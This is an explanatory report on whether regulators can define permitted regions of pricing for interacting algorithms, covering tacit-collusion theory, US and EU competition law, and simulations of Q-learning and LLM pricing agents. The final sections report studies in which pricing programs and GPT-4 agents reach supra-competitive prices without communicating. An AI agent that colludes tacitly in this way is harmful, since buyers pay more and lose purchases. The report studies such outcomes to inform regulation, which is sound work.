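# Can regulators set permitted regions of market behaviour for interacting AI agents?

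## What would a permitted region of pricing or bidding be?

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set prices or bids, usually repeatedly and with little human involvement. Airlines have priced this way for years, and online retailers, hotel chains and ride-hailing companies now do so too. The software uses data such as sales, costs, the time of day and rivals' prices to set a new price. Some programs apply a formula that a person wrote. Others try different prices, record the profit and move towards the prices that have earned the most. The manager who installed such a program may not know what pricing rule it has learned. Repricing can be very frequent. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), found that petrol stations there changed their prices four or five times a day in 2014 and 18 times a day on average by early 2024.

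When several sellers in a market use pricing software, each program adapts to the prices the others set. This can lead to high prices without any agreement between the firms, and competition law mainly targets agreements. An authority might respond by defining a permitted region, meaning the set of prices, bids or pricing methods that a rule allows, regardless of what the firms intended. To set the boundary, the authority needs some account of what competitive pricing looks like and what firms gain by departing from it.

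### Competitive prices and joint-profit prices

*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) defines a competitive outcome as one in which each firm's price maximises its own profit given its rivals' prices. These prices are the competitive benchmark. They can be above cost, because a firm whose product differs from its rivals' can charge more than cost and still keep many of its customers. A price above the benchmark is supra-competitive. If firms at the benchmark raised their prices together, they would all earn more. The prices that maximise their combined profit are the joint-profit prices.

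A small example from *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) quantifies the difference. Two sellers offer competing products, with unit costs of 0.10 for seller 1 and 0.20 for seller 2. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each buyer's values for the two products are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The buyer takes the product whose value exceeds its price by more, or nothing if both prices exceed the values. If seller 1's price p₁ is no higher than seller 2's price p₂, seller 1 sells to a share ½ + p₂ − p₁ − p₂²/2 of buyers, and seller 2 to a share (1 − p₂)((1 − p₂)/2 + p₁). Multiplying each share by the seller's margin gives its profit per arriving buyer. The rounded results are as follows.

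| | Competitive benchmark | Joint-profit prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price of seller 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Price of seller 2 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Profit of seller 1 | 0.160 | 0.171 |
| Profit of seller 2 | 0.114 | 0.120 |
| Joint profit | 0.274 | 0.292 |
| Share of buyers who buy nothing | 27.5% | 39.6% |
| Average buyer surplus | 0.191 | 0.121 |

The sellers gain about 0.018 per buyer from the higher prices, and buyers lose about 0.070, nearly four times as much. Some of that loss is money that passes to the sellers. The rest comes from buyers who would have bought at the lower prices and now go without.

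### Why high prices can hold

If the two sellers met only once, each would gain by cutting its price below the joint-profit level. With seller 2 at 0.66, seller 1 would do best by cutting its price to about 0.52, which would raise its profit from 0.171 to 0.177. With seller 1 at 0.60, seller 2 would do best at 0.56, which would raise its profit from 0.120 to 0.130. One seller also cannot profitably raise market prices on its own. If seller 2 stayed at 0.66 while seller 1 responded with 0.52, seller 2 would earn about 0.108, less than under competition.

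Repetition changes the calculation, because a firm that cuts its price today may face lower prices from its rivals tomorrow. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, set out the logic. Firms can hold a high price when each expects that undercutting would set off retaliation costly enough to outweigh the immediate gain. They need not communicate to have this expectation, and economists call the result tacit collusion. In its simplest form the retaliation is a permanent return to competitive prices. Write δ for the present value of one unit of profit earned next period. A firm then keeps to the high price if

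gain from one period of undercutting ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × profit lost in each later period.

For two firms with identical products and costs, Ivaldi and colleagues show that the condition holds whenever δ is at least one half; for three firms the threshold is two thirds. In the two-seller example, seller 1 needs a δ of about a third to stay at the joint-profit prices, while seller 2, which has more to gain from undercutting, needs about 0.6. Both thresholds are easy to meet, since a firm that reprices daily and discounts the future at five per cent a year has a δ above 0.999. This calculation leaves out whether the firms can see each other's prices, whether demand is steady and whether new sellers can enter, all of which affect how well retaliation works. The threat of retaliation must also be credible. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated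 Games*, restate a classical result that the loss from punishment must be at least as large as the gain from deviating at every stage, including while the firms are carrying out the punishment.

The joint-profit prices are only one of the outcomes that can hold in this way. Prices of 0.55 and 0.60 would pay seller 1 about 0.167 and seller 2 about 0.120, also more than each earns at the benchmark, and a δ of roughly a quarter is enough to support them. The general result is called the folk theorem: if the players are patient enough, repeated play can support almost any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Repeated play can also support competitive pricing. Theory does not predict which outcome a given industry will reach, as Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes pricing algorithms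 as a way of selecting one without supervision. There is no particular reason to expect a program built only to maximise long-run profit to select the competitive outcome.

High prices can also come from bad learning. A program that never learns that a lower price would earn more will charge too much, even without threatening its rivals. A rival that detects this can exploit it by undercutting.

### Four ways to draw the region

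The example can be drawn as a map, with seller 1's price on the horizontal axis and seller 2's on the vertical axis. The benchmark is at (0.50, 0.55). Both prices are higher at the joint-profit point, and patient sellers could sustain many of the points in between. An authority could divide this map, or the pricing methods that lead to points on it, in four ways.

| Dividing line | What the rule allows | What the regulator must know |
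|---|---|---|
| Level | Prices or bids up to a limit | Costs and demand, well enough to estimate the benchmark |
| Best choice | Prices close to the firm's most profitable ones, given what rivals charged | The firm's prices and sales, and a plausible range for its costs |
| Information | Any price from software that reads only approved data | Which data enter the software |
| Reaction | Any price from software that changes prices only at set times, or does not punish rivals' cuts | When prices change, or how the software responds to rivals |

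On the map, a limit on price levels is a rectangle whose upper right corner is at the benchmark or a little beyond it. A best-choice rule instead gives each seller a narrow strip. Seller 1's most profitable price rises only from 0.50 to 0.52 as seller 2's price rises from 0.55 to 0.66, so seller 1's strip is almost vertical. Seller 2's strip is almost horizontal, and the two cross at the benchmark. Rules on information or reactions leave every pair of prices on the map lawful and restrict how the sellers arrive at them.

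A limit on levels is the most direct of the four and requires the regulator to know the most. Caps of 0.50 and 0.55 are right only for these costs and these buyers, and would be too tight or too loose as soon as either changed. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tests such a rule on LLM pricing agents. A simulated regulator places the average market price on a scale between the competitive and monopoly benchmarks and penalises firms when the price stays above the competitive benchmark. The experimenters could compute both benchmarks because they had written the demand function, whereas a real authority would have to estimate them. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, reject price controls for algorithmic markets in general. They expect shortages where the controlled price is too low, surpluses where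 it is too high, and a very large bureaucracy in either case. Wholesale electricity, where regulators already limit some bids, is the main exception to examine.

The best-choice rule, from Hartline and colleagues, treats a seller as non-collusive if its pricing is close to its best response to the market it faces. The authority would measure how much more the firm could have earned by pricing differently, which is known as regret. It would not need to know the benchmark, but it would need some knowledge of costs. Seller 1's collusive price of 0.60 would be its best reply to seller 2's 0.66 if seller 1's unit cost were about 0.26 instead of 0.10, and seller 2's price would be its best reply if its cost were about 0.38 instead of 0.20. An authority that could not rule out those costs would treat the joint-profit prices as competitive. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic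 Collusion, Refined*, found the same weakness in simulations, where learning programs that had settled on prices above the competitive level looked competitive once the auditor accepted costs far above the true ones.

Rules limiting what information pricing programs may use don't require regulators to estimate costs or demand. The argument for them is that a program cannot retaliate against a price cut it cannot detect. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reports that when sellers update their prices at different times, collusive outcomes depend strongly on what information the algorithms use to set prices. But compliance would be hard to check, and MacKay and Weinstein conclude that a ban on feeding rivals' prices into pricing software would probably require someone to review every algorithm. They also concede that the ban could weaken ordinary price competition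 in the short run, because such software also matches rivals' discounts.

Rules on reactions are easier to enforce when they govern only timing. MacKay and Weinstein suggest that all firms in a market might reprice once a day at the same hour, which an authority could easily verify. Restricting the reaction itself is harder. In a toy market with one low and one high price, Harrington would forbid any program whose price depends on the rival's previous price. Firms could charge either price but could no longer reward or punish each other. He warns against applying that exact rule to real markets, where firms have good reason to study rivals' prices when they estimate demand. The authority would then have to separate punishment from ordinary adjustment, perhaps by feeding the program invented price histories and recording the prices it sets. Sivachandran and Paleja propose measuring the distance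 between the mix of prices a program chooses after its rival has cooperated and the mix it chooses after the rival has defected. But a seller that simply plays its best reply also lowers its price a little when its rival does, so a rule would have to specify how much distance to allow.

### How this differs from a ban on agreements

To enforce a ban on agreements, an authority must show that the firms reached an understanding. A high price is not enough to prove this, and courts usually look for communication between the firms. With a permitted region, the authority only has to show that a firm's price or pricing method fell outside it. It does not have to prove intent or show that a second firm was involved. A single firm can break the rule by itself, and can comply whatever its rivals do. Both rules can apply at once, since firms that agree on prices inside the region still violate the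 ban on agreements.

The difference matters because collusion is only one source of high prices. Harrington uses the word only for strategies that reward firms for keeping prices up and punish them for cutting, and notes that a government price floor can produce the same prices without collusion. MacKay and Weinstein describe another source, in which one firm can reprice daily and its rival only weekly. The slower firm expects the faster one to undercut any price cut at once, so it competes less hard, and both firms' prices end up above the benchmark even though each firm acts alone.

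Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, discusses another case, from work by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues. One seller sticks to a fixed pattern of high prices, the other learns its best reply, and both earn far more than they would under competition. Hartline denies that this is collusion, because the second seller is merely competing. But he regards the first seller's conduct as non-competitive and thinks a regulator who wants competitive prices must restrain it. He adds that such a seller may be hard to tell apart from one that is just bad at pricing. A strict enough price limit would catch both sellers, while a best-choice rule would catch only the first. Rules on information or reactions would miss the first seller, because a fixed pattern of prices doesn't use data about rivals or respond to anyone.

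### Three tests for a permitted region

Any proposed region must pass three tests. An authority must be able to define it in terms a firm could apply to its own software before setting a price. The authority must also be able to observe whether firms comply. Finally, the rule must lower prices at a tolerable cost.

The first two tests sometimes conflict. A limit of 0.50 is easy to observe but hard to justify, and a ban on punishing rivals has the opposite problem. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, would add further conditions: firms should remain free to use information and to optimise, each should be able to comply alone and without heavy computation, and the authority should work from market data without access to source code. These conditions favour his own best-choice rule, and the last would exclude much of what an information rule needs.

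The costs in the third test include mistakes. Harrington suggests comparing the probability that a rule prohibits a collusive algorithm with the probability that it prohibits a competitive one. A broader rule prohibits more of both. If the features that help software collude were also the ones that make it useful, no rule could prohibit collusive software without also prohibiting useful software. Harrington thinks the features are mostly different, because a firm can estimate demand without influencing its rivals' next prices, but he presents this as a first impression that needs study.

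A rule may also be clearly defined and easy to observe, yet still fail to lower prices. Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations have been free to cut prices at any time but may raise them only once a day, at noon. Drivers and officials can both check whether stations comply. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026), an early evaluation, found that average retail margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre after the change, with no significant effect on diesel margins.

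## Why does the law look for an agreement instead of a high price?

The German noon rule applies to every petrol station, even if its owner has never spoken to a competitor. But general competition law in the United States and the European Union usually requires proof of some contact between the firms. Judges have defended this requirement with two arguments about human managers: high prices can have innocent causes, and it is hard to write a court order that would stop firms from taking their competitors into account when they set prices.

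### The agreement requirement in the United States

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Read literally, it might forbid almost any business arrangement, so the Supreme Court held in 1911 that it covers only unreasonable restraints. Courts have also merged the three nouns into a single concept, agreement. Harrington collects the Supreme Court's definitions of agreement, which include a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Both describe a state of mind the firms share.

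Once a plaintiff has shown an agreement, the court must decide whether it was unreasonable. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, explained how in his First Circuit opinion in *Clamp-all Corporation v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988). Some agreements, especially price fixing, so rarely have a justification that they are illegal per se, and the court does not ask whether the firms had a good reason. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must then show that the harm to competition outweighs the business justification, or that the firms could have achieved any legitimate aim in a much less restrictive way. The rule of reason considers economic effects, but under section 1 it applies only to agreements, so a court cannot use it to condemn a high price that each firm chose alone.

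The Supreme Court (1993) called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful" in *Brooke Group*, a dispute between two cigarette makers. Liggett, which sold cheap generic cigarettes, accused Brown & Williamson of selling below cost to force Liggett's prices up and protect the industry's tacit collusion. The Court also refused to infer tacit collusion from rising prices. List prices had gone up twice a year from 1986 to 1989, faster than costs according to Liggett's expert. But many smokers paid less than the list price because of discounts, and rising demand could explain the increases equally well, since sales of generics were growing quickly.

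The Court recognised that tacit collusion can be harmful. It accepted that below-cost pricing could violate another statute, the Robinson-Patman Act, if it was meant to create or preserve a stable oligopoly. It added that merger law has long treated the prospect of coordinated pricing as an injury to competition. An authority can therefore block a merger on the ground that it would make tacit collusion easier, but cannot use section 1 against the same firms if they collude tacitly without merging. In the chain Harrington describes, communication leads to collusion, collusion leads to supra-competitive prices, and only the communication is illegal.

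### Inferring an agreement from prices

Firms that fix prices seldom leave a written contract, so courts accept circumstantial evidence of an agreement. The plaintiff must show parallel prices "plus" other facts that would be hard to explain if each firm had decided independently.

A long dispute over text message prices illustrates the method. Between 2005 and late 2008, AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile each raised the price of a single text message to 20 cents, usually from 5 cents and sometimes from as little as 2. Customers sued, and the companies sought dismissal under *Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision that requires a complaint to make a conspiracy plausible and not merely possible. The customers alleged that the four companies controlled 90 per cent of the market, exchanged price information at trade association meetings and raised prices while their costs were falling steeply.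 They also alleged that the companies suddenly replaced a variety of complex pricing structures with a uniform one and then all raised prices by a third. In *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (2010), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit found these allegations sufficient for the case to continue, which let the customers demand documents and question witnesses.

Three years of that produced little, and Posner ended the case in the Seventh Circuit's *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (2015). The customers relied mainly on an email in which a T-Mobile employee called a price increase "colusive". Posner took this to mean tacit collusion, because the same employee had written earlier that T-Mobile did not have to follow the other companies. The prices had not moved in step, and for most of the period T-Mobile charged 5 cents less than Sprint. The price increases came well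 after the trade association meetings, and the customers had no evidence of what the executives had told each other at the meetings.

Posner also examined the usual economic signs of a cartel, such as market shares that never change, and found that tacit collusion could produce every one of them. When a market has few sellers, a secret agreement is easier to run but also less necessary. Economic evidence may therefore establish that firms are not competing, but not that they agreed. Evidence of communication usually decides the case, and two pricing programs that have only read each other's public prices will not have left any.

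The law is less clear when rivals license the same program, because its supplier could act as a channel between them. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), the US antitrust agencies have argued that firms can form an unlawful agreement by accepting an invitation to act together, for instance by contracting with a common software provider. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had independently licensed the same software. Higher prices afterwards did not turn those purchases into an agreement. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a similar claim against casino-hotels in Atlantic City. The plaintiffs alleged that the software processed each hotel's nonpublic data along with its competitors' data, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Leaving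 Las Vegas* (2026) calls it the first such claim to survive a motion to dismiss in a federal appeals court. The plaintiffs must still prove their allegations. Neither case involved firms whose separate programs learn from public prices.

### Can a court order a firm to ignore its rivals?

The best-known defence of the agreement requirement is Breyer's opinion in *Clamp-All*. A maker of pipe couplings had sued competitors that published identical price lists. The First Circuit found only that each competitor had copied the industry leader, which is lawful. Breyer did not think such pricing desirable, but he thought it nearly impossible to devise a remedy that a court could enforce. A firm with few rivals knows that they will probably match a price cut. A judge cannot order the firm's managers to ignore this when they set prices, or check whether they have.

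The same opinion describes an exception, basing-point pricing. Suppose every pipe maker in the country charges for freight as if its pipe came from Chicago. A factory in Atlanta then charges a customer across the street for transport from Chicago. This lets each firm calculate the delivered price its rivals should be quoting to any customer, so a secret discount is easy to spot. Breyer noted that agencies had banned basing-point pricing even where firms had drifted into it without any traditional agreement, because the agencies believed they could devise a remedy. Banning this way of quoting freight does not require anyone to decide what pipe should cost. The ban defines a permitted region by pricing method, and it shows that American law has sometimes not required an agreement when it could specify the forbidden conduct directly.

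Breyer's argument is part of an older dispute. In 1962 Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that a firm in a concentrated market acts rationally when it considers its rivals' reactions, so an order against doing this would require it to act irrationally. Posner, then an academic, replied in 1969 that tacit collusion is a choice, and that penalties could deter it as they deter an ordinary cartel. As a judge, he still had some sympathy for this view. In a 2002 opinion that Harrington quotes, he wrote that a firm which raises its price expecting others to follow can be seen as making an offer, which they accept by raising theirs. By 2015 he had changed his mind, and wrote in *Text Messaging* that tacit collusion was lawful and probably should be.

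He was answering Louis Kaplow, another Harvard law professor, whose book *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013) argues that tacit collusion should violate the Sherman Act. Panner (2018), who represented Verizon in the case, points out that Kaplow had singled out Posner's own 1969 article for praise. Kaplow would judge firms by the economic effect of their pricing, since buyers lose the same amount whether the sellers met in a hotel room or watched one another's prices. He finds it ironic that the law punishes communication heavily because it helps firms coordinate, yet permits the coordination itself when firms can manage it without communicating. The law is therefore most lenient in the markets where collusion is easiest.

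Posner replied in the Seventh Circuit opinion that if tacit collusion were illegal, a seller in a concentrated market would not know what price it could safely charge. It might have to set prices at cost plus a reasonable return, and antitrust law would come to resemble public utility regulation. A new entrant that charged the going price could be prosecuted as a tacit colluder, which would discourage entry where it is most useful. Firms may also avoid pursuing rivals' customers who never shop around, for fear of retaliation, and Posner doubted that a court could decide how vigorously a firm must pursue them.

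These objections are strongest against a limit on price levels. A best-choice rule handles the entrant fairly well, because it allows a price above the benchmark when that is the firm's best reply to its rivals' high prices. It handles the inactive customers less well, because a firm that could profit by winning them but chooses not to would fail the test. The rule would in effect require that firm to compete, as Posner feared.

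Fines and damages would avoid part of Breyer's problem, since a court can impose them without telling a firm what to charge in future. They would not resolve Posner's objection, because a firm still needs to know in advance which prices or methods will get it fined.

### When the pricing rule is software

Harrington thinks the law focuses on communication largely because courts cannot see firms' strategies. A court cannot tell from prices alone whether a manager matched a rival's increase because both firms' costs had gone up or because the manager feared a price war. But outsiders can examine a program's strategy and look for a scheme of reward and punishment in the pricing rule itself.

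A court could also order changes to a program that it could not impose on a manager. It could require the firm to delete rivals' past prices from the program's memory. It could even require the program to maximise only the current period's profit, which comes close to the order that Breyer thought impossible. Such a program has no reason to keep its price high to avoid retaliation, because retaliation reduces only later profits. But the order would also stop the program from planning ahead in useful ways, such as saving stock for a busier day or offering a low price to win customers who will come back. It would not guarantee low prices either, since a program that learns badly can also keep prices high.

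Harrington admits that nobody can read a pricing rule off the code of a large neural network, so investigators would have to rely mostly on test inputs, and that a program that keeps learning may have changed its rule since it set the suspicious prices. Software still weakens Breyer's argument, because a court can now observe and change how a firm responds to its rivals. But even with perfect access, the court would need a standard for which responses to allow, because a seller with no intention of punishing anyone also lowers its price a little when its rival does.

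### Harrington's proposal

Harrington first explains why section 1 would not apply to self-learning software. He assumes that two managers independently install learning programs that receive only ordinary market data. Neither manager expects the programs to collude, but prices rise. The firms have not communicated, and the managers have no shared understanding. An agreement could then exist only if the programs themselves had a meeting of minds, and Harrington doubts that a court would accept that they did. He cites the philosopher John Searle's argument that a computer can manipulate symbols correctly without understanding them. Even if a program did understand its own pricing, a meeting of minds would also require it to understand that its rival's program was raising prices on the same basis.

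Harrington quotes a group of lawyers who argue that a company cannot blame its software, because programmers can build in compliance with the Sherman Act. He replies that compliance would achieve little here. The Act forbids managers to coordinate by exchanging assurances but allows them to coordinate through prices alone, so a program written to obey the same rule could still collude.

He therefore proposes a new basis for liability, which would work as follows.

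1. The authority draws up a list of prohibited pricing algorithms, or of prohibited properties that an algorithm may have.
2. A firm breaks the rule if its program has one of those properties. The ban is per se, so the firm cannot defend itself by showing that the program had benefits.
3. Investigators prove the violation by reading the code or testing the program. They need no evidence of communication or intent.
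4. Firms run the same test on their own programs periodically and, where possible, constrain the learning process so that it never selects a prohibited rule.

The difficult part is compiling the list, which Harrington leaves to a research programme. Researchers would run learning programs in many simulated markets and record whether each run ended in competitive or supra-competitive prices. They would then look for properties of the pricing rules that appear only in the high-price runs. Finally, they would repeat the simulations with those properties blocked, to see whether blocking them made high prices rarer without distorting competitive ones.

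Harrington would compare candidate lists by dividing the probability of prohibiting a collusive program by the probability of prohibiting a competitive one. A list that prohibits 80 per cent of collusive programs and 10 per cent of competitive ones has a ratio of 8. If only 50 of 1,000 programs in use are collusive, that list prohibits 40 collusive programs and 95 competitive ones, so about 70 per cent of the programs it prohibits are competitive. Where collusion is rare, an acceptable list needs a much higher ratio. Harrington does not recommend simply choosing the list with the highest ratio, because a very narrow list could have a high ratio and miss most collusion.

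Harrington bases the legal authority for a ban on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two national antitrust agencies, has mostly used section 5 in cartel cases where one firm invited another to collude and nobody could prove that the other accepted. Harrington thought a ban on collusive algorithms would largely fit the FTC's 2015 policy statement on section 5, except that the statement called for weighing harms against benefits, as under the rule of reason. The FTC withdrew that statement in 2021. Harrington was willing to accept such weighing for algorithms with mixed effects, but this would sacrifice some of the certainty that is the main advantage of a list.

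### Agreement and concerted practice in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It also prohibits concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing but never settle on terms. A concerted practice still requires some direct or indirect contact between the firms. A firm is allowed to observe its rivals' prices and adapt to them on its own.

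The contact can be slight, as in *Eturas*, a case from Lithuania about an online booking system that many travel agencies used. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, explains that the platform announced a limit on discounts through its internal messaging system and built the limit into the software. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice, unless they had objected or could show that they had not gone along with it. Proof that the platform had sent the message was not enough by itself to show that an agency knew of it.

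There is no such notice when self-learning programs reach high prices separately. Brambilla found that no EU or national authority had yet penalised firms in that situation. She argues for interpreting Article 101 in the light of its purpose so that it covers these cases. A court that agreed would have to either find a concerted practice where no person had communicated with another, or treat the programs' responses to market prices as communication. The second approach would be hard to confine to software, because human managers also respond to market prices.

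### Collective dominance

Article 102 of the same treaty offers a route that needs no agreement. It prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, and two or more independent firms can hold such a position together. On 3 September 2026 the Commission adopted the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which confirm that collective dominance can arise from tacit coordination alone. An authority has to consider four things:

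- whether the firms can arrive at a common view of how to coordinate;
- whether each can see if the others are keeping to it;
- whether a credible deterrent discourages departures;
- whether competitors or customers could upset the arrangement.

The prospect of a return to normal competition may be enough of a deterrent, even without a threat. The authority does not have to prove that anyone retaliated. These rules closely follow the economic theory of tacit collusion.

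The Commission expects software to make such findings more common. Tacit coordination is normally easier between similar firms, but the Commission warns in its guidelines that algorithms supplied by online platforms or other third parties may make it easier even between dissimilar ones. Artificial intelligence may also help firms observe their rivals in otherwise opaque markets. Until now, authorities have rarely applied Article 102 to this kind of dominance. The guidelines set out the Commission's position and do not bind the EU courts.

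Holding a dominant position is lawful, so an authority that finds collective dominance must also identify an abuse. Abuse is an objective concept, so the authority generally does not have to prove intent, and a single member of the group can commit it. But the guidelines deal only with exclusionary abuses, such as pricing below cost to drive out a competitor. Firms whose programs keep prices high may not be excluding anyone, and their high prices may even attract new competitors. A charge of excessive pricing, which Article 102 also covers, fits them better. The Commission's tests for dominance apply to that charge too, but the guidelines do not explain how to decide when a price is excessive. To bring the case, an authority would have to estimate what the price should have been.

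## Do pricing algorithms and AI agents reach high prices without agreeing to?

Harrington's proposal starts from a case in which two managers separately install pricing programs and prices rise anyway. Economists have reproduced this many times in computer simulations, but they disagree about why it happens. The reason matters for regulation because a ban on punishing rivals would not lower prices that are high for another reason.

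### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two simulated firms sell similar products at a unit cost of 1. The competitive price is about 1.47, and the price that maximises their joint profit is about 1.93. Each firm's program chooses among 15 prices, from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above 1.93. The program receives both firms' prices from the previous period, but no information about demand and no instruction to cooperate.

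The programs use Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each keeps a table with 225 rows, one for every possible pair of last-period prices, and 15 columns, one for every price it could charge now. The entry Q(s, p) estimates what the program will earn, now and later, if it charges p after the pair of prices s. Once it has charged p, earned a profit π and arrived at a new pair of prices s′, it updates that single entry:

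new Q(s, p) = 0.85 × old Q(s, p) + 0.15 × [π + 0.95 × highest entry in row s′]

The 0.95 is δ, the weight the program puts on next period's profit. Early on, the program often tries a price at random, but it does so less and less until it always charges the price with the highest entry in the row.

Prices settled well above the benchmark. On a scale where 0 is the benchmark profit and 1 is the highest joint profit, the programs' profits reached about 0.85. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its price too, and both soon returned to their old prices. The undercutting was unprofitable, and Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to reward high prices and punish low ones, as the theory of tacit collusion describes.

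The pattern is easy to reproduce. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, and prices ended on average two thirds of the way from the benchmark to the joint-profit level. When one program was forced to undercut the other, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and both programs returned to their earlier pricing in 1,006.

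Learning took two million periods per pair. At 18 price changes a day, the recent average for German petrol stations, that would take about 300 years. Other algorithms are faster. The critical review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) reports that a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network reached high prices sooner in this market, though with slightly lower profits. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* tests a more recent algorithm that can set any price instead of choosing from a list, and reports reward-and-punishment schemes in its successful simulations.

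### High prices from incomplete learning

A Q-learning program updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged, so it learns nothing about the other prices until it tries them again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) changed this for programs that maximise only current profit by having them also calculate, after each period, what every other price would have earned. Prices then fell to the competitive level. Because these programs ignored future profit, the threat of retaliation cannot explain the earlier high prices. Prices had stayed high because the programs had not learned that a lower price would earn more.

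Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* that bidding programs can go wrong in the same way. Two Q-learning programs bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them, in steps of 0.05. Each program stores one value per possible bid and keeps no record of its rival's past bids, so it cannot follow a strategy of punishing the rival. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, competition should drive both bids up to 0.95. Over 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, the average bid settled at 0.24. The same programs bid competitively in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the loser's bid.

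Suppose both programs are bidding 0.30 and one tries 0.40. It wins every auction until the other, which has stopped winning at 0.30, experiments and also moves to 0.40. But the entry for 0.30 still partly reflects the period when both were bidding it, which was more profitable. As the programs learn how little they earn by sharing the auctions at 0.40, they gradually lower their bids. The first-price format encourages this because a winning bidder gains by lowering its bid to just above its rival's. A winner in a second-price auction has no such reason to bid less, since its bid does not affect what it pays.

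Banchio and Skrzypacz then told the bidding programs after each auction what the lowest winning bid would have been. Google has given buyers this information since 2019, when it switched its display-advertising auctions to the first-price format. The programs could now calculate that 0.30 would have earned nothing against a rival bidding 0.40, and bids rose to competitive levels. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) points out that the original low bids came from specific versions of Q-learning, with both bidders using the same one.

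### Does anything deter undercutting?

If incomplete learning can produce high prices by itself, it might also explain the results of Calvano and colleagues. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, showed that prices can look collusive because the programs have not experimented enough. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, questioned the forced-undercut test. A rival may cut its price and then raise it again without following a punishment strategy, and one unprofitable undercut does not show that all undercutting is unprofitable. To show that, an experimenter would have to check every departure from the high price, including longer and more complicated ones. Den Boer and colleagues could do this only for a market with two prices.

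Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched off learning and, using all 15 prices, calculated the most profitable way to play against each trained program. The usual one-period undercut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, as in the original experiment. But the programs had not learned how to undercut profitably. The best strategy earned 17.5 per cent more on average than the program's own, and in all but one pair at least one program could have earned more.

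The supposed punishment followed price increases as well as cuts. When the experimenters forced one program to raise its price to the joint-profit level, the other cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had already found such price wars after price increases. This makes it less likely that the programs had learned a rule for protecting high prices. It does not by itself rule out collusion, because a punishment can in theory follow any departure from the agreed pattern.

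Most of the coordination disappeared when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs that had been trained in different pairs. Prices had been 67 per cent of the way to the joint-profit level, and they fell to 13 per cent. A firm that trains its program in a simulator and then freezes it may therefore get little collusion against real rivals. The result is less reassuring if the program keeps learning. Calvano and colleagues had run the same kind of rematch with learning switched on, and their profit measure fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 before partly recovering.

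These objections weaken the explanation for the high prices more than the finding that prices are high. Calvano and colleagues never claimed complete deterrence, since each program's normal pricing was a best reply to the other's strategy in only about half of their simulations. In a later paper they still classify the collusion as genuine, partly because it depends on how heavily the programs weigh future profit. Buyers pay the same whichever side is right, but a rule built on Harrington's narrow definition of collusion might not cover many of these pairs of programs.

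Q-learning may also be unusual in reaching high prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven other learning algorithms in every possible pairing, in a market where the products were identical and the cheaper seller won all the customers. After ten million periods, prices were competitive in 25 of the 28 pairings.

### Language models as sellers

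Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can set prices without millions of practice periods. A firm can give one written instructions and recent sales data and ask it for a price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tried this with GPT-4 in the market used by Calvano and colleagues. Two agents set prices for 300 periods. Each received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, plus notes it had written for itself. The agents could not exchange messages.

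The instructions told each agent to maximise long-run profit. One version added that the agent should not take actions that undermine profitability. The other added that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Over 21 runs each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were much higher under the first version, and its profits came close to the joint maximum. The second produced an average price of about 1.69. In a further test, Fish and colleagues told the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. In theory this makes collusion harder, but the average price hardly changed.

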